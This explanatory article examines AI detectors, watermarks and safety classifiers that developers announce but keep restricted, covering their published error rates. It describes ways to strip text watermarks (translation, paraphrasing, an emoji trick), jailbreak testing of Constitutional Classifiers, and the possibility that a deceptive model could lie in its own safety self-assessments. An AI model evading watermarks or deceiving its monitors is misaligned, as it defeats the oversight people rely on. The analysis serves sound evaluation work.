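# AI safety tools that developers announce but do not release

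## Announcing a tool, giving access to it and releasing it

Companies that build AI models, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, also build safety tools, which are programs and tests meant to find or reduce the harm that AI systems do. A developer often announces such a tool but keeps it private or gives access only to a few organisations it has approved. People outside the company then have to decide how much to trust its description of the tool and any figures it has published.

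Within a single year, OpenAI opened one detection tool to the public and restricted access to another. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's verification page to learn whether it carries a mark from the company's products. The page looks for C2PA metadata, a signed note inside the file that follows an industry standard for recording where media came from, and for SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text in the European Union. Only approved researchers and expert organisations may use the detector for this watermark, so a teacher cannot use it to check a doubtful essay.

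Part of the difference is technical, because a passage of plain text, unlike a file, has no room for a signed note. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a text therefore depends on each developer opening its own detector, and that most developers keep theirs secret. But OpenAI also chose not to put the text detector on the web at launch, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms.

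### Detectors, safeguards and evaluations

A detector is a program that judges whether a text, image or sound came from an AI system. Most of the people who want one, such as teachers, editors, fact-checkers and regulators, work outside the company that developed the system. Some detectors look for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model leaves in its output. Others work without one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), firms such as Pangram, which sells detection software, lack the secret key to Claude's watermark and so look for habits of phrasing instead. Holding the key gives developers an unusual advantage, because nobody else can read their watermarks unless they allow it.

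While a model is in service, safeguards block, limit or flag harmful use, or harmful behaviour by the model itself. Many are classifiers, which are models that sort inputs or outputs into classes such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed real-time classifiers among its measures against chemical and biological weapons in its February 2026 risk report, along with after-the-fact monitoring, access controls and a bounty programme for people who find flaws. The developer normally uses the safeguard itself, and customers notice it when something is blocked. But a smaller company with its own model might want a copy, and a regulator might want to know that the safeguard works.

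An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to judge its risk. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for tests of a model's propensity to cause harm. The wider sense is more useful here because developers also announce and withhold tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says its safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. It also acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Outside researchers want evaluations too, mainly to compare different companies' models.

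Evaluations and safeguards are often linked. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. An outsider who cannot examine either the test or the safeguard has to take on trust that the danger was real and that the company dealt with it.

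### Degrees of openness

Disclosure means telling outsiders that a tool exists, how it works or how well it performs. Release means letting anyone use the tool, or publishing its code, data or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Restricted access lies between the two. These categories are worth splitting into smaller steps, because each step lets an outsider do something new.

At a minimum, a developer can announce that a tool exists or is coming. In August 2026 Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that OpenAI had told ChatGPT users it planned to extend its provenance signals to text, but had not detailed how or when. An outsider could do little with that announcement except quote it and ask again later.

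A description of a tool's method can let readers work out where the tool should fail without running it. Anthropic explains that its watermark acts only where the model has a real choice between words. Readers can predict from this that the signal will be sparse in computer code and nearly absent from an essay in which Claude only corrected the grammar, and Anthropic confirms both predictions.

Some announcements include performance figures. OpenAI reported that the detector for its text watermark, textGrain, caught about 80% of watermarked passages that were 200 tokens long and about 95% of those that were 400 tokens long. A token is a word or part of one, and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) puts those lengths at roughly 150 and 300 words. A school can use these figures to estimate how many watermarked essays the detector would miss,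 but it cannot tell whether they hold for its own pupils. The tested passages were about psychology, and OpenAI said that detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where writers have less freedom in choosing words.

Under restricted access, outsiders of the developer's choosing can run the tool on material of their own. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* has a list of those eligible for the Claude text detector, which is in private preview. It runs from regulators, law enforcement and the media to independent researchers and schools, and takes in some businesses that must check their own Claude output. (For files, Anthropic has a free public checker, so it draws the same line between files and text as OpenAI.)

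Access can mean much less than being able to use a tool. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked solely from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. For this review, they read about Anthropic's models and safeguards but did not test them.

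Public query access means that anyone can submit an item and get an answer, as with OpenAI's image checker. People who can submit enough items can measure the tool's errors without the developer's help, even if its inner workings stay hidden. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a large body of human and AI writing through four text detectors, three of them commercial. They found that the commercial detectors beat the open-source one, and that one of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. Nobody could run the same study on OpenAI's text detector without OpenAI's approval.

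Developers release a tool most fully when they publish its code, weights or data. OpenAI released the weights of Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details in text. Anyone can study the model, run it on their own machine without sending the text to OpenAI, and keep using it if the company stops supporting it.

### A public method with a secret key

Developers do not take these steps in order, and a tool can be very open in one respect and closed in another. Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Google has also released code for the method (InfoQ, 2026). A competent programmer can therefore build a working watermark and detector, but that detector will not find Claude's watermark.

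The obstacle is the key, a fixed secret that the model and the detector share. Suppose the model is describing the weather and "overcast" and "grey" would do equally well. Normally a random number determines which word it uses. With the watermark on, the key and the few words before it determine the choice instead, in a way that still looks random to a reader. The detector repeats the calculation on the finished text and checks how well the words match the choices the key would have favoured. Text that Claude had no part in writing matches only as well as chance allows, while a long passage from Claude matches too well to be explained by chance. Without the key, even someone who knows the method perfectly cannot do the calculation.

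OpenAI published several detection rates for its text detector, which the public cannot use, but gave none when it introduced its public image checker in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Outsiders are still better off with the image checker because they can test it themselves on a few hundred images.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

The detection rate is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. A developer who reports only the detection rate has said very little, because a tool that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

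OpenAI reported its 80% for short passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. Suppose that a publisher receives 10,000 passages of that length and that 1,000 of them carry the watermark. The other 9,000 may be human writing or the work of some other company's model. If the detector performs as reported, the counts come out like this:

| | Watermarked | Not watermarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
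| Flagged | 800 | 90 | 890 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,910 | 9,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 890 flags, 800 are correct, or about nine in ten. If only 100 of the 10,000 passages carry the watermark, the same detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 99 others, so more than half of its flags are false. Users cannot work out which of these situations they are in from the published rates alone. They also need some idea of how common watermarked text is among their own passages.

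There is also a trade-off between the two rates. A detector typically produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score gets a text flagged. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that users first set the error rate they can tolerate and then compare detectors under that cap. Under a strict cap of one false positive in 200 human texts, only Pangram could still detect AI writing accurately.

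Misuse detectors are also harder to test than watermark detectors, because testers know which texts they generated with a watermark but have no complete list of harmful conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after replying. The safeguard flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. The 78% therefore measures agreement with the stronger classifier and does not account for harm that both miss.

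### System cards

Much of what the public learns about a model's safeguards and evaluations comes from its system card, a report that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is typical. It first describes what the model can do, then covers a wide range of safety evaluations, including tests of safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend).

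A system card discloses information about a model's tests but does not by itself give access to them. The developer chooses which tests to report, usually runs them, and writes up the results, and readers may see a score without seeing the questions. Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports, in which it makes its case for how much danger its models pose. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of Claude and on the classifiers that block certain actions there. The public version is partly redacted.

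### Neighbouring cases

If a developer builds a tool and never mentions it, there is no public claim to compare with the facts. Such tools surely exist, but outsiders can say little about them.

A developer may also hold back a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had an internal model, called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. When a company withholds a model because it is dangerous, doing so is a protective measure. Withholding a detector or a safeguard needs a different justification, because it keeps the protection inside the company.

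Sometimes a developer releases a tool and later withdraws it. OpenAI put a classifier for detecting AI-written text on the web in January 2023 and removed it that July because of its low accuracy. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that it recognised 26% of AI-written text in the company's own test. The public had months to try the classifier, which is not possible with a tool that a developer keeps internal.

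### The cases at the end of 2026

The table includes some released tools for comparison. Its entries may soon be out of date because OpenAI plans to release textGrain's technology as open source and Anthropic plans to widen access to its text detector.

| Tool | Developer | What the developer disclosed | Who has access in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain text detector | OpenAI | Method and detection rates | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
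| Image, audio and PDF checker | OpenAI | The signals it looks for | Anyone |
| Claude text detector | Anthropic | Method and known limits; the key is secret | Eligible organisations and some businesses |
| Claude Content Checker, for files | Anthropic | The open standard it reads (C2PA) | Anyone |
| SynthID-Text | Google | Method and code | Anyone can run the code, with a key of their own |
| Self-assessment of conversations | Anthropic | Method and agreement with another classifier | Anthropic |
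| Classifiers against chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic | Descriptions in risk reports | Anthropic |
| Monitoring of internal use of Claude | Anthropic | Description in a redacted report | Anthropic; METR's reviewers read the internal report |
| Privacy Filter | OpenAI | Model weights | Anyone |
| Safety evaluations in system cards | Anthropic and other developers | Descriptions and scores | Differs from test to test; some questions stay secret |

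## Detectors of AI-made text and images: what was claimed and what was later published

Outsiders have learned of three OpenAI tools for recognising AI-written text since 2023. The company opened a classifier to everyone in January 2023, and it had by far the worst figures of the three. In August 2024 OpenAI was still holding back a watermark, and in October 2026 it introduced another, textGrain. The public has never been able to run a detector for either watermark.

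### The public classifier of 2023

OpenAI's classifier judged a text from its wording alone, with no hidden mark to look for. In the company's own test, it recognised only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly labelled 9% of human-written ones as likely AI-written. At those rates, even if half the texts in a collection were AI-written, about a quarter of the texts it flagged would have been human-written.

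OpenAI published both figures when it opened the tool, and warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. The company withdrew the tool that July.

### The watermark that OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a text watermark that had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents the newspaper had seen, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The documents also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

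OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a watermark and said it was taking a deliberate approach. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes two of the risks behind that caution. People could get round the mark, and it might disproportionately affect non-native English writers. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) adds a third risk, that even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag many texts when millions of people use a service. Whether or not these reasons justified withholding the tool, they show that OpenAI expected determined users to remove the mark, which a reader would not have guessed from the 99.9% figure.

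### How a text watermark works

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, first proposed using a secret key instead of a random number to choose each word in 2022, while working at OpenAI. Anthropic traces its own watermark to his proposal.

Suppose a model has written "The results were" and gives "surprising" a probability of 0.5, "unexpected" 0.3 and "striking" 0.2. The program feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. This produces a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, say 0.40 for "surprising", 0.90 for "unexpected" and 0.70 for "striking". In Aaronson's scheme, the model picks the word with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. The values are 0.16, 0.70 and 0.17, so the model writes "unexpected". The hash would give different numbers after other words, and averaged over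 all the numbers it could give, the model picks each word exactly in proportion to its probability.

The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes r for each word in the finished text and adds up −ln(1 − r). "Unexpected" adds 2.30, while a word with an r of 0.40 would have added 0.51. If someone wrote the text without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per word. The average is higher in watermarked text because watermarking favors words with a high r.

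The last step is a statistical test. An unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens scores about 200, give or take about 14. Only one such passage in a hundred should score above 234, so a detector with a target false positive rate of 1% flags anything above that. For 400 tokens, the threshold is 448. If the watermark raises the average to 1.2 per token, a 200-token passage scores about 240 and will often miss the threshold by chance, while a 400-token passage scores about 480 and will usually clear it.

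SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Claude's watermark also uses, replaces the formula with a tournament. The model draws several candidate words according to its own probabilities, and the key assigns each a number. In each round, the candidate with the higher number advances. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the detector recomputes the numbers for the words in the text and averages them.

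### textGrain

In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words determine each choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. OpenAI's textGrain keeps some randomness. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how it works. The key and the preceding tokens sort the model's vocabulary into blocks and fill a table with pseudorandom numbers, one row for each block. The scheme selects a column of the table and raises the probabilities of the blocks with high numbers in that column. The model then picks a word from the chosen block according to its ordinary probabilities. The detector scores each word and adds up the scores, much as Aaronson's does.

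textGrain uses an "entropy budget" to limit how far the key can influence the choice of word. The key can use up no more than a set fraction of the available entropy, which measures how open the choice is. A choice between two equally likely words has 1 bit of entropy, whereas a choice between one word at 99% and another at 1% has about 0.08 bits.

This leaves a detector with less evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analysed the effect in text that people have partly overwritten. They consider a text of n tokens, where a fraction of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark and the openness of each choice is about n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. They prove that once p + q exceeds 1/2, no test can reliably detect the basic form of textGrain, however long the text. Aaronson's scheme stays detectable as long as 2p + q is below 1. With p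 = 0.2 and q = 0.4, for instance, Aaronson's scheme still works and textGrain does not. If the choices stay wide open (q = 0), the two conditions are the same, so textGrain is at a disadvantage only in predictable text.

These results concern very long texts and do not give a detection rate for an essay, but they make one of OpenAI's statements harder to interpret. According to Rijo, the company said that textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. Readers cannot tell how much predictable or heavily edited text the comparison included.

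OpenAI introduced its textGrain watermark to comply with the EU's rules on marking AI text, and the company is marking much less text than it could. In the EU, it watermarks text for eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, on every plan. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, although customers using certain models through OpenAI's API can switch it on in any country. A school in Canada could get access to the detector and still find nothing in its pupils' ChatGPT essays, because they normally wouldn't be watermarked.

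OpenAI decides case by case who may use the detector. Those it approves learn only whether a passage contains an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the user or the conversation. OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

### Why short, factual and rewritten text defeats it

Watermarks are hard to detect in short passages because there are too few tokens to distinguish the score from chance. They are also hard to detect in factual text, as in computer code, because the key can influence few of the token choices. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence stating that Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next.

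Rewriting watermarked text makes the watermark much harder to detect. OpenAI's detector found the watermark in 92% of passages before editing, 66% after testers replaced 10% of the words, and 17%, the figure in Rijo's headline, after they replaced 25%.

The hash explains why the drop is so steep. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that textGrain and SynthID-Text both feed the four preceding tokens into it. If someone changes one word, the detector computes the wrong number for that word and for the four after it. If each word is one token, a word keeps its mark only when it and the four words before it are unchanged. If the changes also fall at random, changing 10% of the words leaves 0.9^5, or 59%, of the marks intact, and changing 25% leaves 0.75^5, or 24%.

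If a watermarking scheme looked back at only one token, each edit would remove less of the watermark. But common word pairs would then affect the score in nearly every text, and Dao and colleagues found that this makes some keys much more likely to flag human writing. Looking back at more tokens reduces these false alarms but makes the watermark easier to remove by editing.

People can also remove marks of this kind without changing the words by hand. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson lists some easy ways: translating the text between English and French, having an open model paraphrase it, or asking for a reply with emojis between the words and then deleting the emojis. The emoji trick works because the model chose each word with an emoji among the preceding tokens, and that emoji is missing from the text the detector checks.

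### Comparing the 99.9% with the figures for textGrain

The figure fell from 99.9% in 2024 to 80% in 2026, but the published evidence does not show that the tool got worse or that the earlier figure was exaggerated. The 2024 figure applied only when there was enough new text, and detection depends heavily on length. Dao and colleagues could not use OpenAI's detector, so they rebuilt textGrain from the company's technical report. On passages of about 1,000 tokens, with a target false-positive rate of 1%, their version found 99.9% of the watermarked texts.

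| Tool | Measured by | Text | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of 2023 | OpenAI | Test set of English texts | 26% | 9% |
| Watermark held back in 2024 | OpenAI, in internal documents | "Enough" new text | 99.9% "effective" | Not reported |
| textGrain | OpenAI | Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% | 1% target |
| textGrain | OpenAI | Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% | 1% target |
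| textGrain | OpenAI | A quarter of the words replaced | 17% | 1% target |
| textGrain, rebuilt | Dao and colleagues | About 1,000 tokens, unedited | 99.9% | 1% target |

The 2024 figure may be a detection rate on long, unedited ChatGPT text, but it could also be an overall accuracy. A company might even call a detector 99.9% accurate because it correctly labeled 999 of 1,000 human texts, regardless of how much AI text it missed. The newspaper's account describes an earlier watermark, which may not behave like textGrain, and omits the passage length, the false positive rate and whether the text was edited. OpenAI reported most of these details with its 2026 figures, so those figures are more useful even though they are lower.

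### What a 1% target means

OpenAI calls the 1% false positive rate a target, and Dao and colleagues show how a watermark's actual rate can differ from it. The mathematics behind a watermark guarantees the rate on average over all the keys a company might draw, but a company draws one key and uses it on everything. In their example, nine keys out of ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company that drew the tenth key would wrongly accuse ten times as many people as it expected.

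Real keys vary less than that. The researchers ran each of 1,000 randomly drawn keys on a dozen collections of text, most of them containing 10,000 passages. The rebuilt textGrain did fairly well. Its average stayed close to 1%, and even on the worst collection only 4.5% of the keys went above 1.5%. Some keys went above 2%. The high figures come mainly from wording that recurs across many documents, such as the licence notices at the top of program files, because a key that happens to give extra weight to the words of a notice does so every time the notice appears.

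OpenAI's key is probably good, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI could test the key on a large sample of human writing and publish the result. It could also require stronger evidence before flagging text. Dao and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.0025% instead of 1%, which kept false positives acceptably low for every key they tried. At that threshold, the rebuilt textGrain still caught 99.9% of long passages, although detection fell more for short ones.

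### A thousand essays

A hypothetical school with access to the detector runs it on 1,000 essays each year. In one year, 200 of the essays come from a model that marks its text, and in another, 50 do. The table uses OpenAI's detection rates of 80% for short unedited passages and 17% for passages with a quarter of the words replaced, and it assumes that the false positive rate really is 1%.

| Marked essays | Detection rate | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Marked essays missed | Share of accusations that are wrong |
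|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 160 | 8 | 40 | 5% |
| 200 | 17% | 34 | 8 | 166 | 19% |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 9.5 | 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 17% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 41.5 | 53% |

(The halves are averages over many such schools.)

The same eight or so innocent pupils are falsely accused whether the detector catches most of the marked essays or hardly any. Pupils who edit marked essays by rewording them mostly escape detection, while those who paste them in unchanged are usually caught. The school cannot settle a doubtful case by running the detector again, because the same text and key always give the same score.

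If the key happened to flag 2% of human writing, the false accusations would double, to 16 in the first year and 19 in the second. The 2023 classifier would have made 52 correct accusations and 72 false ones in the first year, and 13 correct and about 85 false in the second. textGrain is far better than that classifier, at least on text that nobody has edited.

The example understates the detector's performance on unedited essays. Most school essays are longer than 150 words, so the detector should catch more than 80% of the unedited ones. But the example also overstates the detector's overall performance, because it counts essays from models that leave no OpenAI mark as unmarked, and the detector will pass nearly all of them.

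### Google's and Anthropic's text watermarks

Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, well before the EU's rules applied, and published far more about its method than OpenAI had about its own. It reported a live test on nearly twenty million Gemini responses, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. The test measured whether the watermark made answers worse, not how often a detector would find it in an essay.

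Because the code is public, Nemecek and colleagues could measure this themselves. They ran SynthID-Text on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 open-ended questions. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 39% of the watermarked answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. Those rates are well below OpenAI's 80% and 95% for textGrain, but they do not show that textGrain is better, because the models and subject matter were different and the researchers used a simple average of the scores rather than the trained detector Google also supplies.

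On code, the detector did only slightly better than chance. Given one watermarked program and one unwatermarked program, it would have ranked the watermarked one higher about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

The trained detector may have the opposite problem. No formula predicts how it will score unmarked text, so its operator has to set the threshold from a sample of such text. Dao and colleagues used ordinary web pages, and the detector worked well on similar pages. On Python code, however, all 1,000 keys exceeded the limit, and the average key wrongly flagged more than a third of the programs. The researchers suspect that Google and Anthropic use a version of this detector but could not confirm it, and either company may have set its thresholds more carefully.

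Anthropic marks more text than OpenAI does. In August 2026 it announced that new Claude models would watermark their output worldwide, because it had no durable way to confine the mark to one region. It has since extended the watermark to many older models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives 2 December as the EU's deadline for those older models. Anthropic warns, however, that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if a developer has changed certain settings for how the model picks its words.

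Anthropic was slower to provide its detector, and in August it said only that it would soon offer one. Neither of its two public explanations includes a detection rate or a false positive rate. To know how far to trust a result, an organisation has to get access to the detector and measure the errors itself, or ask Anthropic.

Anthropic gives more detail about what a positive result means. The watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the full mark, since Claude chose every word. If a pupil wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it into English, the detector could not distinguish it from an essay written entirely by Claude.

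Outsiders have checked some of Anthropic's other claims. The company says it adds no hidden characters, and people who inspected Claude's output character by character found none. It also says the watermark has no practical effect on quality. Outsiders can't compare marked and unmarked text from the same Claude model, but Nemecek and colleagues made that comparison with their two open models. In prose, the watermark made no more difference than running the model a second time. In code, Gemma did equally well with or without it, while Llama's share of working programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. These results broadly support Anthropic's claim about quality, but leave slight doubt about code.

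Anthropic's assurance that the watermark cannot identify a user is harder to test. The published method contains no information about users, but a company could give each customer a different key and then check which key matched a text. The output would look the same to outsiders. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this.

Critics of Claude's watermark have not always had better evidence than its developer. Within a week of the announcement, a tool meant to remove the watermark had more than ten thousand stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tool's makers had published no evidence that it worked, and users could not check because they had no detector.

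### Images

For images, OpenAI moved from restricted access to a public tool. In May 2024 it gave a group of researchers a preview of a classifier to detect images from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. OpenAI reported that the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It flagged only about 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators.

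OpenAI says that the public checker it opened on 19 May 2026 builds on lessons from the preview. Unlike the preview, the checker looks for marks that the company added when it made the image, including a signed C2PA note and a SynthID watermark. A screenshot or a change of file format can strip out the note, but the watermark is in the pixels and is more likely to survive. On 31 July OpenAI extended the checker to audio and opened it to other companies' software.

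If the checker finds neither mark, it gives no result either way. This is sensible because someone may have removed the marks, and at launch the tool covered only content from OpenAI. A journalist can therefore use it to confirm that a suspicious photograph is AI-generated, but not to rule that out. Anthropic's public file checker is narrower because it reads only the signed note, so it will not detect a screenshot of a chart that Claude made.

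Watermarks in pixels can also cause false alarms. Dao and colleagues tested three image watermarks, not including SynthID's, on collections of images that included photographs, chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages. The target false positive rate was 1%, but for one watermark, Stable Signature, 11.9% of the keys exceeded 1.5% on the collection with the worst results. X-rays and screenshots would be good material for testing OpenAI's checker, which anyone could do without the company's permission.

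## Classifiers and monitors that developers describe but keep inside

Anyone can upload a few hundred X-rays to OpenAI's image checker and count the false alarms. The safeguards on a chatbot are much harder to test, because the developer runs them on its own servers. The public usually gets a sentence along the lines of "X protects our model and catches 90% of misuse". It combines four claims:

- X exists.
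- X runs on live traffic, the conversations that people actually have with the model.
- X performs as stated, with a tolerable number of false alarms.
- People do less harm with the model than they would have done without X.

When a company says it has built a classifier, outsiders can usually accept that the classifier exists, because the company has little reason to make it up. Other claims about it need different kinds of evidence. Server logs could show where the classifier ran, and a test on labeled conversations could show how much it catches, but neither would show that it had prevented any harm.

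### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Checking every conversation for misuse takes a lot of computing if a separate safety model has to reread the whole exchange along with the company's rules. Anthropic's self-assessment avoids most of that computing by questioning the model that has just replied, which still has the conversation in memory. Zhang and colleagues write that after each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026) reports that users do not see this exchange and that it adds less than 2% to the computing, whereas some separate classifiers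 take nearly a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 had a detection rate of 78%, and 94% for high-priority conversations, at a false positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with a stronger classifier, which is a model working from written instructions. Anthropic has not released that classifier either, so outsiders have to trust its judgments when they evaluate self-assessment.

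Suppose 1,000 conversations involve misuse and the stronger classifier catches 800 of them. If self-assessment catches 78% of those 800, it catches 624. It may also catch any number of the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Anthropic's comparison cannot narrow this range, because any of those 200 that self-assessment flagged would have counted as false positives. The comparison also wrongly counts it as a success when both flag the same harmless conversation.

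The lower end of that range seems more likely because of how Anthropic trained Claude. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic then rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to that model's. A model trained this way will tend to miss what the stronger model misses, which the article lists as a weakness of the method. It also lists the risk that a model able to deceive people in its answers could lie in its assessments.

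The 78% is still informative. It shows that a very cheap check reproduces most of what an expensive one finds, which matters to a company that cannot afford to run the expensive one on everything. Anthropic also tried removing all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Detection in those areas hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%, so Claude had not simply memorised a list of forbidden topics. In a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest found about 16% of the violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false positive rate. (The 96% presumably comes from a different set of conversations than the 78% for Fable 5, which is a reminder of how much these rates depend on the test.)

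A 1% false positive rate produces a lot of false alarms when misuse is rare. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. To deal with this, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night, and staff review the accounts that collected several high-priority flags in a day. An innocent user with 20 conversations has an 18% chance of at least one false flag but only about a one in 1,000 chance of three or more, if the errors are independent. Often they won't be, because someone like a security researcher who asks similar harmless questions all day may set off the same false alarm each time. For such cases, Anthropic can add a note to the instruction that lists the work it has permitted.

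Self-assessment flags a conversation after Claude has answered, so unless Claude refused, the user already has the answer. When Anthropic tested the method as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, and the company uses it for later review instead.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block harmful exchanges as they happen. The first version, from early 2025, had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate training examples from it. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single way of phrasing requests that gets a model to give detailed harmful information on almost any question in a field such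 as chemical weapons.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. This is a rate per attempt, and attackers can try again, so it does not measure the share of attackers who get through. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 20 would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, so the true risk could be much lower or higher.

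Blocking also has drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, reports that the first version needed 23% more computing and had a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic, and that both made it less practical.

Outsiders have tested Constitutional Classifiers more than any of Anthropic's other internal safeguards. Before the launch, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype for a cash reward, and none found a universal jailbreak. But TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported that the prototype had what Anthropic called "impractically high refusal rates". Customers therefore could not have used it. Anthropic trained a more permissive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, challenging participants to make it answer a set of forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Some participants got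 past every stage, and Anthropic later found further weaknesses in the first generation through its own testing.

That week of testing is better evidence than the 4.4% figure, even though it made the classifiers look worse, because Anthropic did not choose the attackers or write the attacks and could not have hidden a failure for long.

The successor screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more, which reads the question and the answer together. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million, where the first version would have refused 3,800. It also reported that testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, but it did not repeat the open challenge on the scale of 2025.

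These rates can go out of date quickly. Anthropic warned in its May 2025 report on its safeguards that "the overall effectiveness of our safeguards may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt. The company also changes the threshold for blocking requests. For Claude Fable 5, it set a wider safety margin than for earlier models, accepting that the classifiers would block more harmless requests. A refusal rate measured on an older model may therefore not apply to Fable 5.

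### Traffic that the classifiers never saw

Anthropic began deploying models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models to provide feedback. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed anything.

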